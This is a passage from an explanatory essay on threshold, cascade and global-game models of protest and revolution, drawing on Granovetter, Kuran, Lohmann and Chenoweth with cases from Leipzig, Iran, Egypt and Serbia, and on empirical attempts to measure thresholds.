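No other outcome is possible, because the reasoning spreads inwards from the extremes. Someone whose estimate is below 0.013 thinks the regime has at least a 40% chance of falling even if nobody joins, so they join regardless. People with slightly higher estimates can work this out and count on those participants, so joining becomes worthwhile for anyone with an estimate below about 0.09. The next step raises this cutoff to 0.16, and the process continues until the cutoff reaches 0.613. A similar argument starts with people who think the regime is too strong to fall even if everyone joins, and works down to the same number. If everyone knew that θ was 0.5, neither argument could start, because nobody would think either extreme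 possible.

This result depends on people having little information in common. Angeletos (2004), in *Morris-Shin and Global Games*, adds a public estimate of the regime's strength, such as a newspaper report that everyone reads. There is always a single outcome only if

private error ≤ 2.5 × (public error)²

where both errors are standard deviations and 2.5 is the rounded value of √(2π). With a private error of 0.05, several outcomes become possible once the public error is below about 0.14, even though each person's own estimate is still much more accurate than the newspaper's. Suppose the newspaper's error is 0.10 and it puts the regime's strength at 0.55. At a cost of 0.4, people may be so cautious that the regime falls only if its true strength is below about 0.01, or so bold that it survives only if its strength is above about 0.99. For practically any strength in between, the outcome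 again depends on what people expect of each other.

The newspaper has this effect because its readers learn from it about each other as well as about the regime. A reader who sees a low estimate knows that everyone else has seen it too, and may join even if their private estimate is somewhat higher. This fits Chwe's account of public events quite well. Such events let people coordinate, and for the same reason make the result harder to predict from the regime's strength alone.

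A failed revolt also shows everyone that the regime isn't very weak. In the longer version of the model by Angeletos and colleagues, people can try again, but because of this public information there is always an equilibrium in which nobody does. As people gather new private information, another attack may become possible but not inevitable. Quiet periods can then alternate with periods in which a revolt might break out at any moment. The regime's strength may determine whether it eventually falls, but not when or after how many attempts.

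Global games also cast doubt on the idea that leaders start revolutions by giving people something to rally around. Bueno de Mesquita points out that leaders can't move people from one equilibrium to another if there is only one. They can still persuade people that the regime is weak or unpopular, and so change the cut-off at which people join. Which view applies depends on how accurate people's public and private information is, and both are hard to measure in a country where people hide their opinions.

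### Do payoffs matter enough?

In *A unified theory of collective action and social change* (2007), Medina argues that tipping models give too small a role to the costs and benefits of acting. The book opens with a dictator who is thinking of raising the water tax by 500%, as Gallego (2008) recounts in a review, *El sentido común en la teoría de la acción colectiva*. One adviser says that citizens will leave any revolt to others, however high the tax is. Another says that they will revolt if they happen to expect each other to, whatever the tax. A third says that they will revolt only if expected turnout passes a tipping point, which is the same for a tax of 1% as for a tax of 500%. The head of the secret police, who knows less theory, thinks that a 500% tax will bring people onto the streets.

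Medina sides with the policeman. He writes that accidents and changes of mood do affect which equilibrium a society reaches, but that researchers have used this as an excuse to ignore economic conditions. He proposes looking at each equilibrium's stability set, which is the set of starting beliefs that lead people to that equilibrium. The idea comes from the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who used stability sets to select one equilibrium. Medina instead uses the size of each set to estimate how likely its equilibrium is.

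Anauati, Feld and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Action*, set out a simple case. Joining costs c, and participants receive an extra benefit s if the action succeeds, on top of a benefit B that everyone receives. In a large group where the chance of success equals the share who join, a person joins if they expect a share of more than c/s. If every starting expectation from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the chance that everyone joins is

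1 − c/s

With a cost of 1, increasing participants' extra benefit from 2 to 4 raises the chance of success from 50% to 75%. If they get no extra benefit, as in Olson's account, nobody joins.

Anauati and her co-authors tested this with 320 students in Argentina, who played in groups of ten. Each student could keep a point or invest it, and the chance of success rose with the share who invested. The researchers chose four sets of payoffs for which the theory predicted success rates of 0%, 25%, 50% and 75%. More students invested as the payoffs rose, as Medina's method predicts, but overall they cooperated more than it predicted. Students also expected more of the others to invest when the payoffs were higher. Better payoffs therefore increased cooperation both by lowering the turnout students had to expect before they would invest and by raising their estimates of turnout.

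Medina's objection applies more to how people use tipping models than to the models themselves. Schelling derived thresholds from payoffs, so a change in payoffs can move the tipping point. In the group with a standard deviation of 0.20, lowering the mean threshold from 0.40 to 0.36 moves the tipping point from 28.8% to 16.6%. The third adviser is wrong by Schelling's reasoning too. Stability sets add a way to turn the tipping point's position into a probability. If all starting expectations are equally likely, the same change raises the chance of success from 71% to 83%.

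Medina's formula includes the extra benefit to participants, s, but not the benefit to everyone, B. Repealing the water tax would help people who stayed home as much as people who revolted. In a large population, a higher tax therefore makes revolt more likely only if it also lowers the cost of joining or increases the extra benefit to participants, perhaps the satisfaction of having helped.

The probabilities also depend heavily on what people are assumed to believe at the start. If a strike starts from nothing and people expect tomorrow's turnout to match today's, participation stops at the low equilibrium whether the tipping point is 16.6% or 28.8%, so the chance of a general strike is zero.

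## Can threshold models explain revolutions that nobody foresaw?

In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini told close associates that the Shah of Iran would suppress the protests against him. In December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for somewhere he could live after his permission to stay in France ran out in April. The Shah fled in January. The economist Timur Kuran (1989) collected many such misjudgements in *Sparks and prairie fires*. A CIA study 16 months before the Shah's fall had found his position very secure, and Lenin had predicted in a speech in Switzerland in early 1917 that his generation would not live to see the revolution.

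Historians have since found many causes for both revolutions, including corruption, secret police, hunger and war. Kuran wanted to know why people had been able to predict so little from causes that seem so obvious in hindsight.

### Hiding one's opinion

Timur Kuran's answer is preference falsification, which means publicly expressing a preference that differs from your private one because of social or political pressure. Your private preference is the position you would take in a secret ballot. If a hated government looks strong, its opponents pretend to support it, which makes it look stronger.

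In Kuran's model, people know they are too unimportant to change the outcome, so they choose a side for personal reasons. One is reputation, since each side rewards its supporters, and more generously as it grows. The other is integrity, because pretending is unpleasant. Kuran told Yascha Mounk in an interview that the unpleasantness varies with the person and the context.

Thresholds follow from these two motives. Suppose private preferences run from 0, wholly for the government, to 1, wholly for the opposition. Publicly supporting either side brings 10 points multiplied by that side's share of the population, and the government adds 4 points in jobs and protection. Honesty is worth up to 10 points, and less the further a person's public position is from their private one. Someone with private preference x will support the opposition once its share, S, is large enough that

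10S + 10x ≥ 10(1 − S) + 4 + 10(1 − x)

This simplifies to S ≥ 1.2 − x. Without the government's extra 4 points, it would be S ≥ 1 − x.

| Private preference | Threshold with the 4 points | Threshold without them |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 80% |
| 0 | Never joins | 100% |

With the extra 4 points, even the people who most want a new government wait until 20% of the population opposes the old one. If nobody is protesting, nobody will start, even if everyone's private preference is 1. Kuran concludes that growing discontent can prepare a revolution but cannot set one off by itself. Something also has to change what people expect each other to do or what they gain by taking sides.

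Removing the 4 points lowers every threshold by 20 percentage points and turns the most discontented people into instigators. A government can therefore cause its own fall by loosening its control, even though the change is popular. Kuran quotes Alexis de Tocqueville's remark that the most perilous moment for a bad government is usually "when it seeks to mend its ways." The Shah had given the press more freedom and allowed open trials for civilians in military courts shortly before the protests grew.

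The claim that discontent cannot trigger a revolution depends on everyone valuing honesty equally. In the example, a person with private preference 1 who valued honesty at 14 points would protest alone. Kuran's 1991 article on Eastern Europe, *Now Out of Never*, let people differ in how much they valued honesty. He called the level of opposition at which someone changes sides that person's revolutionary threshold. *Streets and Crowds in (Post-) Communist Romania* describes it as the point where the external cost of joining the opposition falls below the internal cost of falsifying one's preference.

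### Ten people and one bad day

Kuran's 1991 article illustrates the argument with a society of ten people. The first two rows below are his main example, and the third is his variation on it. The fourth adds a recession that makes most people angrier.

| Situation | Thresholds of the ten people (%) | Final opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 10% |
| Person 2 drops to 10 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 90% |
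| The same drop, but person 3 is at 30 | 0, 10, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 20% |
| Recession, with person 2 still at 20 | 0, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 100 | 10% |

At first only person 1 opposes the government. Then person 2 has an unpleasant encounter at a ministry, and her threshold falls from 20 to 10. She joins person 1, which brings in person 3, and the opposition grows until only person 10 still sides with the government. If person 3's threshold had been 30, the same encounter would have added one dissident without causing a revolution.

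The arithmetic is the same as in Granovetter's square. Kuran adds a reason why the thresholds are hidden even from the ten people themselves, none of whom knows how close the others are to changing sides. A visitor would find one open dissident in ten both before person 2's bad day and after the recession, although after the recession seven more people would be waiting for a single person to move.

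Granovetter had noticed a version of this problem in 1978. If women who adopt birth control keep it secret, the number of users may have passed many of their neighbours' thresholds without the neighbours knowing.

The example became popular again during the Arab uprisings of 2011. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (Slee, 2012) describes cascade models as one of the strongest currents in the debate at the time. On 28 January, *Tunisia… Egypt… Yemen…* (Duck of Minerva, 2011) quoted a simplified version by the political scientist Josh Tucker, in which nobody protests until something puts one person on the street. President Hosni Mubarak of Egypt resigned two weeks later. Tucker had concluded only that a repressive regime with accumulated grievances could always fall suddenly, which had already been true of Egypt for years.

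### Why it looks inevitable afterwards

Kuran proposed a measure of how close a society is to such an upheaval, which he called revolutionary potential. It is the size of the jump from the present equilibrium to the higher one, minus the size of the push needed to start it. When there are three equilibria, this equals the distance from the tipping point to the high equilibrium. In the group with a mean threshold of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.20, it is 99.9% − 28.8%, or about 71 percentage points. An observer who could see only that 3.3% were taking part could not calculate it.

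A revolution brings out the missing information, but also many false claims, because people who changed sides late have reason to say they had opposed the old regime all along. Four years before the Iranian revolution, most politically significant Iranians rushed to join the Shah's new party, and many later said they had resented it. Kuran mostly believes them, but warns that anyone who served a fallen government has this motive.

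After a revolution, historians notice evidence that fits the outcome more readily than evidence that doesn't, and they assume that a great event had a great cause. Marxist accounts of 1917 point to strikes in the preceding decades, but according to Kuran there were far fewer strikes in the decade before the revolution than in the decade before that. Writers who attribute the Iranian revolution to falling oil revenues after 1975 rarely ask why the economic shocks of the 1970s caused no revolution in Turkey, Brazil or India. In experiments that Kuran cites, people who knew an outcome overestimated how well they could have predicted it, and training reduced this bias but didn't remove it.

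The fall of communism in Eastern Europe has a similar range of explanations. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Poles and Catholics like to stress the Polish pope's visits, while Germans and Hungarians single out the Hungarian reformers who let East Germans escape to the West.

The same theory explains why new regimes often turn on their own supporters. If many people joined the revolution only because it was winning, they might join a counter-revolution for the same reason. Kuran suggests that Iran's new rulers, who had just seen how fast a government could lose its support, had good reason to fear this.

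Kuran's *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995) extended the argument to future revolutions. He had earlier been somewhat more hopeful that better surveys of private opinion might make it possible to track revolutionary potential. But publishing such a survey could start a revolution, or warn the government in time to prevent one.

Some evidence of hidden opposition exists from before 1989. In confidential surveys by a youth research institute in Leipzig, the share of East German apprentices who identified strongly with their country fell from about half in 1985 to fewer than one in five in late 1988, while there was little public protest. Poland's partly free elections of June 1989 came close to the secret ballot in Kuran's definition. The opposition movement Solidarity won every seat it was allowed to contest in the lower house and 99 of the 100 seats in the Senate.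 Both cases support Kuran's claim that people wanted change more than they showed, but an observer could not have learned from them what it would take for people to protest or when they would do so.

### Leipzig, Monday by Monday

Unlike the Iranian and Russian revolutions, the protests in the East German city of Leipzig were held at the same place and time each week. People gathered after the Monday peace prayers at the Church of St Nicholas and then marched around the city centre. The figures below are common but fairly rough estimates.

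| Monday in 1989 | Approximate attendance |
|---|---|
| 25 September | 5,000 to 8,000 |
| 2 October | 10,000 to 20,000 |
| 9 October | 70,000 |
| 16 October | 100,000 to 120,000 |
| 23 October | 200,000 to 300,000 |
| 30 October | About 300,000 |
| 6 November | 400,000 to 500,000 |

The Berlin Wall opened three days after the last of these marches. Leipzig had just over half a million residents, though many of the later marchers came from elsewhere.

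This looks like Granovetter's rule, with each week's turnout meeting the thresholds of the next week's recruits. The political economist Susanne Lohmann offered a different account in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994). In her model, people protest to signal their dissatisfaction, and everyone else learns from the turnout how bad the regime is. If enough people reveal that they are unhappy, the regime loses its remaining support and collapses.

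In this model, the effect of a protest depends on who marches, whereas Granovetter's basic rule counts all marchers equally. Suppose a resident thinks it equally likely that most of the country detests the government and that most of it is content. A committed dissident would march in either case, so seeing one march does not change the resident's estimate. An ordinary office worker might have a 4% chance of marching if the country is angry and a 1% chance if it is content. Because the worker is four times as likely to march in an angry country, seeing one march raises the resident's estimate that the country is angry from 50% to 80%. A thousand known dissidents may therefore have less effect than a few dozen people who look as if they have never protested before.

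The two accounts also differ on how people respond to disappointing turnout. If 20,000 people marched last week and 70,000 march today, anyone with a fixed threshold is at least as willing to join as before. In Lohmann's model, people compare turnout with what they expected. A march of 70,000 can discourage them if they had expected 100,000, because they infer that discontent is less widespread than they thought.

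Lohmann studied five cycles of demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991. Protest rose and fell as the issue changed from the communist regime to German unification and then to the economy. A model with fixed thresholds in which nobody drops out could produce the rise of autumn 1989 but none of the declines. Lohmann's model can produce both, but it is also easier to fit to the data because nobody recorded what turnout people expected each Monday.

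The growth in the marches after 9 October is not evidence for one model over the other. That evening, thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen were waiting, and many marchers feared a massacre like the one in Beijing in June, but the security forces held back. By the following Monday, people knew both that 70,000 others had marched and that nobody had shot at them. Either fact could have brought out the next 40,000 people, and we cannot tell from the attendance figures how much each contributed.

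### What participants reported

The sociologists Karl-Dieter Opp and Christiane Gern surveyed 1,300 Leipzig residents in 1990 about what they had done in 1989. In *Dissident Groups, Personal Networks, and Spontaneous Cooperation* (1993), they reported that friends critical of the regime had done much more than opposition groups to bring people onto the streets. Most of the marchers came without a call from any organisation. Discontented people knew that others would be near the church on Monday evening and went there too.

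This fits the network threshold models, in which people respond to their friends, better than models in which they respond to the size of the whole crowd. Kuran would expect the survey to be biased, because respondents were describing their part in a successful revolution a year later, when having taken part was respectable. That bias probably inflates the number who said they had marched, but it is less clear why it would make friends seem more important than groups.

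Charles Kurzman, another sociologist, used interviews and eyewitness accounts to study how Iranians decided whether to protest. In a 1996 article and in *The Unthinkable Revolution in Iran* (2004), he found that people still considered the Shah's forces strong and dangerous. They joined once the opposition seemed viable, meaning large enough that it might win. Kurzman estimated that more than 10% of the population marched on 10 and 11 December 1978. These Iranians were more willing to protest when they expected many others to join, unlike the Hong Kong students who stayed at home when they expected a larger march.

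That finding supports the basic idea of thresholds but fits poorly with parts of Kuran's account. Kuran puts much weight on the Shah's relaxation of repression, but the protests kept growing after soldiers shot demonstrators in Tehran in September 1978. Kurzman also emphasises that people were confused. Many did not know what they would do until they saw what was happening around them, and some came to want a revolution only once it seemed possible. If so, Iranians had less to hide in 1977 than Kuran supposes, and no survey of private opinion could have revealed preferences they had not yet formed.

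### Could any outcome contradict the model?

Once an analyst knows whether a protest failed or became a revolution, they can choose a set of thresholds that would have produced that outcome. Since nobody measured the thresholds in advance, the model fits either outcome, and one may reasonably suspect that it doesn't explain either.

Granovetter suggested using a person's place in the order of joining as an estimate of their threshold, but acknowledged that this procedure was "tautological". To avoid the problem, he proposed finding out which kinds of people had low thresholds in one village, using that to estimate the thresholds in another, and then predicting what the second village would do. This is much harder for revolutions, because a country has few of them and each one changes the country.

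He also said, in effect, that the model would be falsified if most people had thresholds of 0% or 100%. That could in principle have been the case in 1989. The Nation's *History Didn’t Bring Down the Berlin Wall—Activists Did* points out that the East German marchers also drew on events abroad, including marches in Hungary that spring and Solidarity's victory in Poland. In September, Hungary let East Germans cross its border into Austria. Perhaps the people of Leipzig were all reacting to the same news, like Weber's pedestrians opening their umbrellas in the rain.

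The weekly figures are evidence against the purest form of this idea, because a single piece of news should bring most people out at once, not over seven Mondays. But there was fresh news every week, so news could still explain the gradual turnout. The best evidence that people responded to each other comes from the participants, most of it recorded after the event.

### When thresholds move

A related criticism is that thresholds change too quickly to explain a revolution. Barrie, in *The Process of Revolutionary Protest*, combined surveys, interviews and a catalogue of events from the Tunisian revolution of 2010 and 2011. The factors associated with taking part changed significantly during the uprising, as it drew in new groups and generated new demands. Barrie argues that such protests rarely begin as revolutionary or democratic, but become so as they grow. The protest someone joined in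 January may therefore have had different aims from the one they ignored in December.

Granovetter replies that thresholds are specific to a situation and need to stay fixed only until the group reaches an equilibrium. He doubted that crowds usually change people's minds. He was less sure about religious revival meetings, where people seem to be converted on the spot, though he noted that troubled lives had predisposed many of the converts. Tunisia looks somewhat like the revival meeting, which counts against his reply, and a revolution that lasts for weeks gives people more time to change their minds than a riot does.

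The model can include outside changes. Suppose the government in Kuran's main example responds to person 2's defection with a crackdown that raises everyone's threshold by 10 points. The first nine people then have thresholds of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90, and the tenth has a threshold of 110.

| Opposition when the crackdown begins | Final opposition |
|---|---|
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% |

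The crackdown stops the cascade at its current point, so it saves the government if it comes after two defections but achieves nothing after nine. If it also makes people angry enough to cancel the extra fear, the cascade continues as before. Changing the thresholds in this way is informative as long as the changes are based on independent evidence, such as a record of arrests. An analyst who can adjust them after every turn of events can again fit the model to any outcome.

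The model leaves out governments' decisions about when to crack down. Kuran assumes that both sides keep fixed positions, and defends this by saying that a regime cannot reinvent itself in the few weeks that a cascade takes. The Shah abolished the Women's Ministry and jailed some of his own former ministers, but nobody would have believed him if he had suddenly embraced Khomeini's programme. This defence is persuasive about concessions but much less so about force. The Chinese government used its army in June 1989 and survived, while the East German authorities held theirs back in October and lost power. Thresholds may explain why so many people were in the street on both occasions, but not why only one government ordered its troops to fire. Global games include the regime's strength as a variable, but they too usually leave out its decisions.

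### Where the organisers went

Cascade models can make revolutions seem spontaneous, and the one in Petrograd in February 1917 very nearly was. Rumours of a food shortage had filled the streets with queues, a large industrial complex had locked out 20,000 workers, hundreds of off-duty soldiers were wandering about, and women workers had left their factories early to celebrate Women's Day. Kuran reports that the combined crowd brought down the monarchy within four days.

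*Overcoming collective action problems in Egypt* (Farrell, 2011) points to a Wall Street Journal report on the small group that planned the first march to Tahrir Square in 2011. The planners worried most about the riot police, who had contained protests for years. They announced 20 meeting places and kept a 21st secret, in a crowded working-class district, so that a crowd could form there before the police arrived. Their main achievement was to give people with fairly low thresholds a crowd to see, and someone who knew only the thresholds of Cairo's residents would have missed this.

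Leaders still matter in Kuran's account. They can publicise hidden discontent, which raises the turnout people expect. They can also change what people privately want, and make joining more rewarding or staying loyal more dangerous. Khomeini did all three. He took particular care over the army, telling his followers to appeal to the soldiers' hearts even if the soldiers fired on them. Kuran also says that a whole generation of talented leaders may still fail if too few people are ready to listen.

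The objection is stronger against the ten-person example, where person 2 simply has a bad day, than against the full theory. But the theory doesn't explain how organisers emerge in a country that arrests them, or why some are better at organising than others.

### The 3.5% rule

Activists often cite a more precise number, 3.5%. Posner's *Introduction to Activism* repeats the popular version, that it takes around 3.5% of the population actively taking part in protests to ensure serious political change. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth introduced the figure in a 2013 talk, based on data that Chenoweth and Maria Stephan had collected on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. All of the campaigns aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. No campaign in the data had failed after at least 3.5% of the population took part in its largest event.

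Chenoweth's figure is the level at which participation peaked, while a tipping point is the level at which participation begins to grow by itself. The rule also concerns whether the government gives way, rather than how many people join, which is what tipping points concern. The figure is still easy to mistake for a tipping point. Armitage, in *How Popular Movements Achieve Regime Change*, mentions it while describing how a persistent minority draws in many others once it passes "a critical point."

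The tipping point can be far from 3.5%, as an invented case shows. Suppose that every country's tipping point is 0.5%, that every movement that passes it grows to 5%, and that the government then falls. Every movement that exceeded 3.5% would have succeeded, although nothing special happens at 3.5%. A researcher could equally propose a 2% rule or a 4% rule. An organiser who took 3.5% literally would think a movement of 1% was far from success when it was already growing by itself.

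In a 2020 update covering nonviolent campaigns from 1945 to 2014, Chenoweth also identified two campaigns that failed despite exceeding the rule's participation threshold. The 1962 revolt against Brunei's monarchy involved about 4% of the population, and the uprising that began in Bahrain in 2011 involved more than 6%. Foreign troops helped both monarchies. The other 16 of the 18 campaigns above the threshold succeeded, a rate of 89%. With so few cases, the underlying success rate could plausibly be between about 65% and 99%.

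Chenoweth now calls the 3.5% figure a rule of thumb, a description of past campaigns that may not hold once movements deliberately aim for it. Most successful campaigns never reached 3.5%. If organisers put all their effort into one day of huge turnout, they may reach the number without the strikes, defections and years of preparation that usually accompanied it.

These cautions mattered in 2025, when American protesters adopted the figure as a goal. Reaching it would have required about 12 million people, and the "No Kings" protests that October drew an estimated 5 to 7 million. The protesters also opposed the conduct of an elected government, a different aim from those of the campaigns in Chenoweth's data.

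Estimates differ on whether the Belgrade protest of 15 March 2025 passed 3.5% of Serbia's population. The interior ministry put the crowd at 107,000, or 1.6%, while an independent monitoring group estimated 275,000 to 325,000, or between 4% and 5%. President Aleksandar Vučić was still in office at the end of the year. Even on the higher estimate, it is debatable whether this case breaks the 3.5% rule, because the students who led the movement first demanded accountability for a deadly collapse at a railway station and only later called for early elections.

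## Have thresholds and tipping points been measured?

Observers disagreed about how many people filled the centre of Belgrade in March 2025. Thresholds are even harder to measure than crowds, because a threshold describes what a person would do at levels of participation that may never occur. Granovetter compared it to a demand schedule in economics, which lists how much a consumer would buy at every possible price. Economists observe purchases only at the few prices that arise, and infer the rest of the schedule from consumers' characteristics and market outcomes. Granovetter hoped sociologists could infer thresholds in a similar way.

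### Reading thresholds from the order of joining

The basic method is to infer people's thresholds from the order in which they joined. Granovetter admitted that this was tautological. For example, if 100 villagers adopt a new crop one at a time, the first has seen nobody adopt it, the second has seen one person, and the last has seen 99. The method therefore gives them thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, like the original crowd in the square. It would give the same thresholds to 100 villagers who had ignored each other and picked their dates at random.

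The order in which people join therefore doesn't prove that they influenced one another. Friends also tend to share politics, incomes and sources of news, so they often act at about the same time for the same reasons. Sociologists call this tendency of similar people to associate homophily, and its effects look much like influence in a record of who joined when.

Even when people do respond to each other, someone who joins late may have been ready to join earlier. In the group whose thresholds have a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.20, an action that starts at 30% spreads to nearly everyone. The next table compares the recruits' actual thresholds in three of the rounds with the thresholds an observer would infer by counting people as they joined.

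| Round | Recruits' actual thresholds | Thresholds inferred from the order of joining |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.1% to 40.4% | 40.4% to 50.8% |
| 6 | 40.4% to 50.8% | 50.8% to 70.6% |
| 7 | 50.8% to 70.6% | 70.6% to 93.7% |

The recruits in round 7 respond to the growth they saw in round 6, but by the time the observer counts them, many others have joined. The faster an action spreads, the more the method overestimates people's thresholds.

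*The Opacity Problem in Social Contagion* (Berry, Cameron and colleagues, 2017) shows that better records of the order in which people acted can't always remove this error. Suppose three people all know each other, one with a threshold of 0 and two with thresholds of 1. Once the first has acted, both of the others are ready to act. Whichever acts last will have seen two people act, so the method gives that person a threshold of 2 instead of 1.

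Thresholds are easier to measure if we know when people looked at what their contacts were doing and decided not to join. Someone who stayed out when three contacts were taking part and joined when four were has a threshold of exactly 4. Someone who stayed out at three, next looked when there were seven, and then joined could have any threshold from 4 to 7. Berry and colleagues simulated networks of 1,000 people to find out how often this information gives an exact threshold.

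| Average number of contacts | People who joined | Joiners whose threshold is known exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 721 | 113 (16%) |
| 16 | 924 | 43 (5%) |
| 20 | 983 | 13 (1%) |

They then used only the exact cases to estimate how thresholds depended on a personal characteristic, and predicted everyone else's threshold from that characteristic. The typical error had been 3.1 to 8.1 times the unavoidable minimum, and it fell to less than 1.4 times. But in these simulations the characteristic explained about 90% of the variation in thresholds, much more than researchers can expect from age or income.

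Berry and colleagues followed 50 hashtags among 3.2 million Twitter users, treating each tweet as a moment when the user was looking at the site. About a fifth of adoptions had an uncertain threshold. For 19 of the hashtags, this uncertainty could reverse the conclusion about whether seeing a second contact use the hashtag made people more likely to adopt it. The problem tended to be worse when adopters formed tight clusters, where Centola and Macy expect behaviour to spread best if people need to see several examples before adopting it.

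### Predicting five Korean villages

Granovetter reports that David Dozier, in a 1977 doctoral dissertation, tested whether some villages could be used to predict others, with data from 23 rural Korean villages. The data gave the month each woman first used family planning, if she did so between 1964 and 1973.

Dozier estimated the thresholds of women in 18 villages from the order of adoption and used regression to relate those thresholds to the women's characteristics. He used the resulting equations to predict the distribution of thresholds in each of the other five villages, then applied Granovetter's rule to calculate how far adoption would spread. He also made predictions by ordinary regression, without thresholds, and compared both sets with actual adoption.

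The threshold model did worse than ordinary regression when the equations explained less than half of the variance in thresholds. Above 50%, its accuracy improved "dramatically", and many of its predictions were close to perfect.

Part of the reason may be that a regression's predictions vary less than the thresholds themselves, because they leave out the variation it can't explain. Suppose a village has normally distributed thresholds with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.15. This is above the critical standard deviation for that mean, 0.122, so nearly everyone adopts. If a regression explains half the variance, its predicted thresholds have a standard deviation of only 0.15 × √0.5, or 0.106. With those thresholds, the model would predict that adoption stops at 1.3%. The regression would have to explain about two-thirds of the variance for the model to give the right answer in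 this village. In a village far from a critical value, a regression that explains much less might be enough, as Granovetter also expected.

Granovetter was cautious about Dozier's result. Some of the characteristics in the equations could not have been measured before the period when the women were adopting, and they were so closely tied to the thresholds that they explained very little. In an invented example, a woman's approval of contraception after five years of using it would "predict" early adoption very well, but nobody could have used it to forecast her adoption. Five villages are also few for such a test. The result shows that the procedure can work with good enough information, but not whether anyone could have had that information in 1964.

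### Spain, May 2011

On 15 May 2011, tens of thousands of people demonstrated in 59 Spanish cities against the political response to the financial crisis. Hundreds then camped in city squares until the local elections a week later. In *The Dynamics of Protest Recruitment through an Online Network*, Gonzalez-Bailon, Borge-Holthoefer and colleagues (2011) tracked 87,569 Twitter users from 25 April to 25 May and collected 581,750 messages about the protests. They counted a user as having joined when that user first sent a protest message. The user's threshold was the share of the accounts they followed that had already sent one.

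The estimated thresholds were spread roughly evenly from 0 to 1, with peaks at 0 and one half. Taken at face value, this contradicts the bell curve that Granovetter assumed and looks more like his example of the crowd in the square, whose thresholds are evenly spaced.

But we would also expect an even spread if nobody had influenced anyone. Suppose a user follows nine accounts, and all ten people send their first message in a random order. The user is equally likely to come in any position from first to tenth, so the share of contacts who went earlier is equally likely to be 0, 1/9, 2/9 and so on up to 1. Nearly everyone in the Spanish sample eventually sent a message, because the researchers had built the network from people who sent them. The peak at one half may also be partly arithmetic, since a user who follows any even number of accounts can have a share of exactly one half, but only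 a user who follows a multiple of ten can have a share of exactly 0.3.

Measured thresholds can look similar when people influence each other and all have the same threshold. In one of Berry and colleagues' simulations, 5% of people started the action and everyone else had a threshold of 20%. The basic method again gave a roughly even spread of thresholds, with about a tenth of people at 100%. The Spanish data therefore can't show whether thresholds follow a normal curve. They also include few people who never joined, so the top of the distribution is missing.

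Gonzalez-Bailon and colleagues found that people who joined before the first demonstration had needed less local pressure than those who joined later. The researchers describe these early joiners as the movement's leaders. However, only about 10% of the sample had joined before the demonstration, so hardly anyone could have seen a large share of their contacts active by then.

Their most interesting finding is that most users joined after a sudden rise in the number of active contacts, which suggests that people respond to how fast a movement is growing as well as to its size. Under Granovetter's rule, by contrast, 40% participation has the same effect whether it took a day or a month to reach. But a dramatic piece of news could produce the same pattern by activating a user and the user's contacts at once, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't control for homophily or for news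 outside Twitter.

They compared the periods before and after the media began to report the protests. They argue that if news coverage had recruited people directly, more users would have joined without any active contacts, and this did not happen. But by then so many accounts were active that it was hard for anyone to join without an active contact, whatever their reason.

### Changing the number people see

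Researchers can avoid most of these problems by choosing how many participants each person sees. In *Social information and political participation on the internet*, Margetts, John and colleagues (2011) asked 668 people in Britain whether they would sign six petitions on international issues such as whaling, climate change and fair trade. A control group of 173 saw no signature counts. The other 495 saw counts of fewer than 100 for two petitions, between 100 and a million for two, and more than a million for two. The counts were genuine, because the researchers had found real petitions on each issue with very different numbers of signatures.

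| Signatures shown | Share of petitions signed |
|---|---|
| None | 61.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 60.6% |
| 100 to 1 million | 63.4% |
| More than 1 million | 66.7% |

Only the highest category differed from the control group by more than chance could easily explain. The figures had no clear effect on whether people gave 20p of real money to the cause.

Margetts and colleagues read this as support for Schelling's S-shaped curve, with a tipping point at about a million signatures. The evidence for a jump there is weak. The top two categories differ by 3.3 percentage points, which chance could plausibly produce with 990 decisions in each. Among petitions with more than a million signatures, those with larger totals did not attract more signers. Participants also could not know what share of the potential signers a million represented.

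The results are easier to interpret as a participation curve. People chose to sign about 61% of the time when almost nobody else had, and still refused 33% of the time when more than a million people had signed. If large totals did not put anyone off, about 6% of decisions depended on the number of signatures. Signing a petition from home therefore seems close to the case Granovetter considered uninteresting, in which hardly anyone's choice depends on anyone else's. This isn't surprising, since signing takes a minute and carries no risk.

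Signature counts may influence which petition people sign more than whether they sign one. *How digital design shapes political participation* (Hale, John and colleagues, 2018) studied a change to the British government's petition website in March 2012, when its homepage began to list the six petitions that had gained the most signatures in the past hour. The researchers had recorded the signatures on all 19,789 petitions every hour, so they could compare the periods before and after the change. The daily total of signatures did not increase, but the most popular petitions gained at the expense of the others.

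This result reflects real behaviour on a large scale, although the list also made six petitions easier to find, which would have helped them even without any figures. It suggests that most visitors had already decided to sign something and were choosing which petition. A campaign can therefore snowball while total participation stays the same.

The growth of individual petitions doesn't look much like a group passing its tipping point either. A threshold cascade can be almost invisible for a long time and then speed up, but successful petitions usually started fast. Hale and colleagues report from their earlier work that the ability of a petition's existing signatures to attract new ones fell to 0.1% of its starting level within ten hours. Petitions that reached 100,000 signatures in three months had, on average, collected 3,000 in those first ten hours.

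### Overturning a convention

To find a tipping point directly, researchers need several similar groups in which they can vary the number of committed people. For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the website paired people at random, showed each pair a photograph of a face and asked both people to name it. They gained 10 cents if they typed the same name and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Participants saw only their partner's answer and did not know their group's size.

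Every group soon settled on a name. The researchers' accomplices, who made up between 15% and 35% of each group, then began to use a different one and kept using it whatever anyone else did.

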